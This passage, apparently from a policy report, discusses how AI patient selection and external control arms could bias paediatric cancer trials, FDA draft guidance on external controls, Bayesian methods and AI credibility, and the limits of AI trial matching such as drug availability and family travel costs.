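AI could cause the same error. If software chose the children most likely to do well, as one reading of paragraph (3) allows, those children would probably do better than the historical average whatever drug they received. Researchers would have to apply the same selection to the past patients, using the same data, before comparing the two groups.

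As a compromise, researchers could run a hybrid trial, giving the new treatment to 152 children and the standard treatment to 76, then borrowing information worth another 76 children from past records. The trial would need 228 new children, which would take about four and a half years to enrol. Researchers could also check the past records against the 76 children on standard treatment. If the outcomes differed, they could give the records less weight, but the trial would lose some statistical power.

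### The FDA's position

The FDA cautiously accepts external controls in some cases. According to the introduction to its February 2023 draft guidance, companies can use either past patients or current ones from another setting as controls. Pink Sheet's *External Controls* reports that the draft discourages externally controlled trials in all but a few situations. Companies should choose their data sources, eligibility rules, outcomes and analysis before the trial starts, according to CenterWatch's *FDA Guidance Allows Alternative Data Sources for External Control Arms*. Otherwise a company could try several groups of past patients and report the one that made its drug look best.

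The agency has long been more flexible about cancer drugs that shrink tumours. AgencyIQ's *Regulators, stakeholders weigh in on external controls for oncology trials* notes that the agency has approved some of these drugs based on single-arm trials. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so a high response rate is fairly convincing without a comparison group. A high rate of event-free survival is less convincing, because many children do well on standard treatment.

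Recent FDA drafts give companies more flexibility in designing trials. In September 2025, the agency encouraged developers of cell and gene therapies for small groups of patients to consider designs with external controls. A 2026 draft covers Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with a trial's own results and suit hybrid trials. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* explains that the weight given to outside data should depend on their strength and relevance. Becaris Publishing's *FDA draft guidance clarifies use of Bayesian methods in clinical trials* says researchers should also check whether the old and new data conflict.

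In June 2026, the FDA proposed a framework for approving a drug on the basis of one adequate and well-controlled trial, which needs a sound comparison, plus confirmatory evidence (King & Spalding, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals*, 2026). In the same draft, the agency prefers outcomes that matter directly to patients over indirect measures (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

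Companies can't be sure how the FDA will apply all this. BioSpace's *FDA reversals in rare disease space highlight confusion around external controls* describes mixed signals in its decisions. RAPS's *Docket commenters call for flexibility in rare disease trial design and evidence* reports that some commenters on the agency's rare disease policy asked it to rethink its focus on randomized trials. For a childhood cancer with 50 possible recruits a year, a company would be wise to agree on the design with the FDA before enrolling anyone.

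The FDA's main document on AI is a draft guidance from January 2025. It proposes that companies show a model is credible for its particular use, with stricter checks where a mistake would do more harm, according to Craven (2025), in *AI in drug development*. The draft covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes drug discovery and some uses that only make operations more efficient, according to Mondaq's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It would therefore probably not cover software that suggests trials for a doctor to review, but it would cover a model that chose the past patients for a control group.

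The FDA and the European Medicines Agency added ten general principles in January 2026. FDA Commissioner Marty Makary, a strong supporter of AI, and the agency's chief AI officer have since left. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports doubts about how fast the work will continue. In November, the FDA (2026) still described a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority.

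### What matching cannot fix

Software can match children only to trials that exist, and each trial needs a company to supply the drug and someone to pay for the research. *The PedAL/EuPAL Project*, about an international programme for childhood leukaemia, reports that most drugs approved over the past decade for adults with acute myeloid leukaemia are unavailable to children or not licensed for them. When several trials open for the same rare cancer, they compete for the same few children, and better matching won't increase the number of patients.

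Distance and cost also remain obstacles. If the nearest trial is 500 miles away, a parent may have to stop working, pay for somewhere to stay and find care for their other children. *From matching to facilitation* argues that the accuracy of matching is no longer the main obstacle, since the share of adults who join cancer trials has barely changed in two decades despite better software. Children join trials at a higher rate, but their families face the same costs. The bill's $100 million a year is for "AI-driven solutions" at the CCDI and would be hard to use for travel or lodging.
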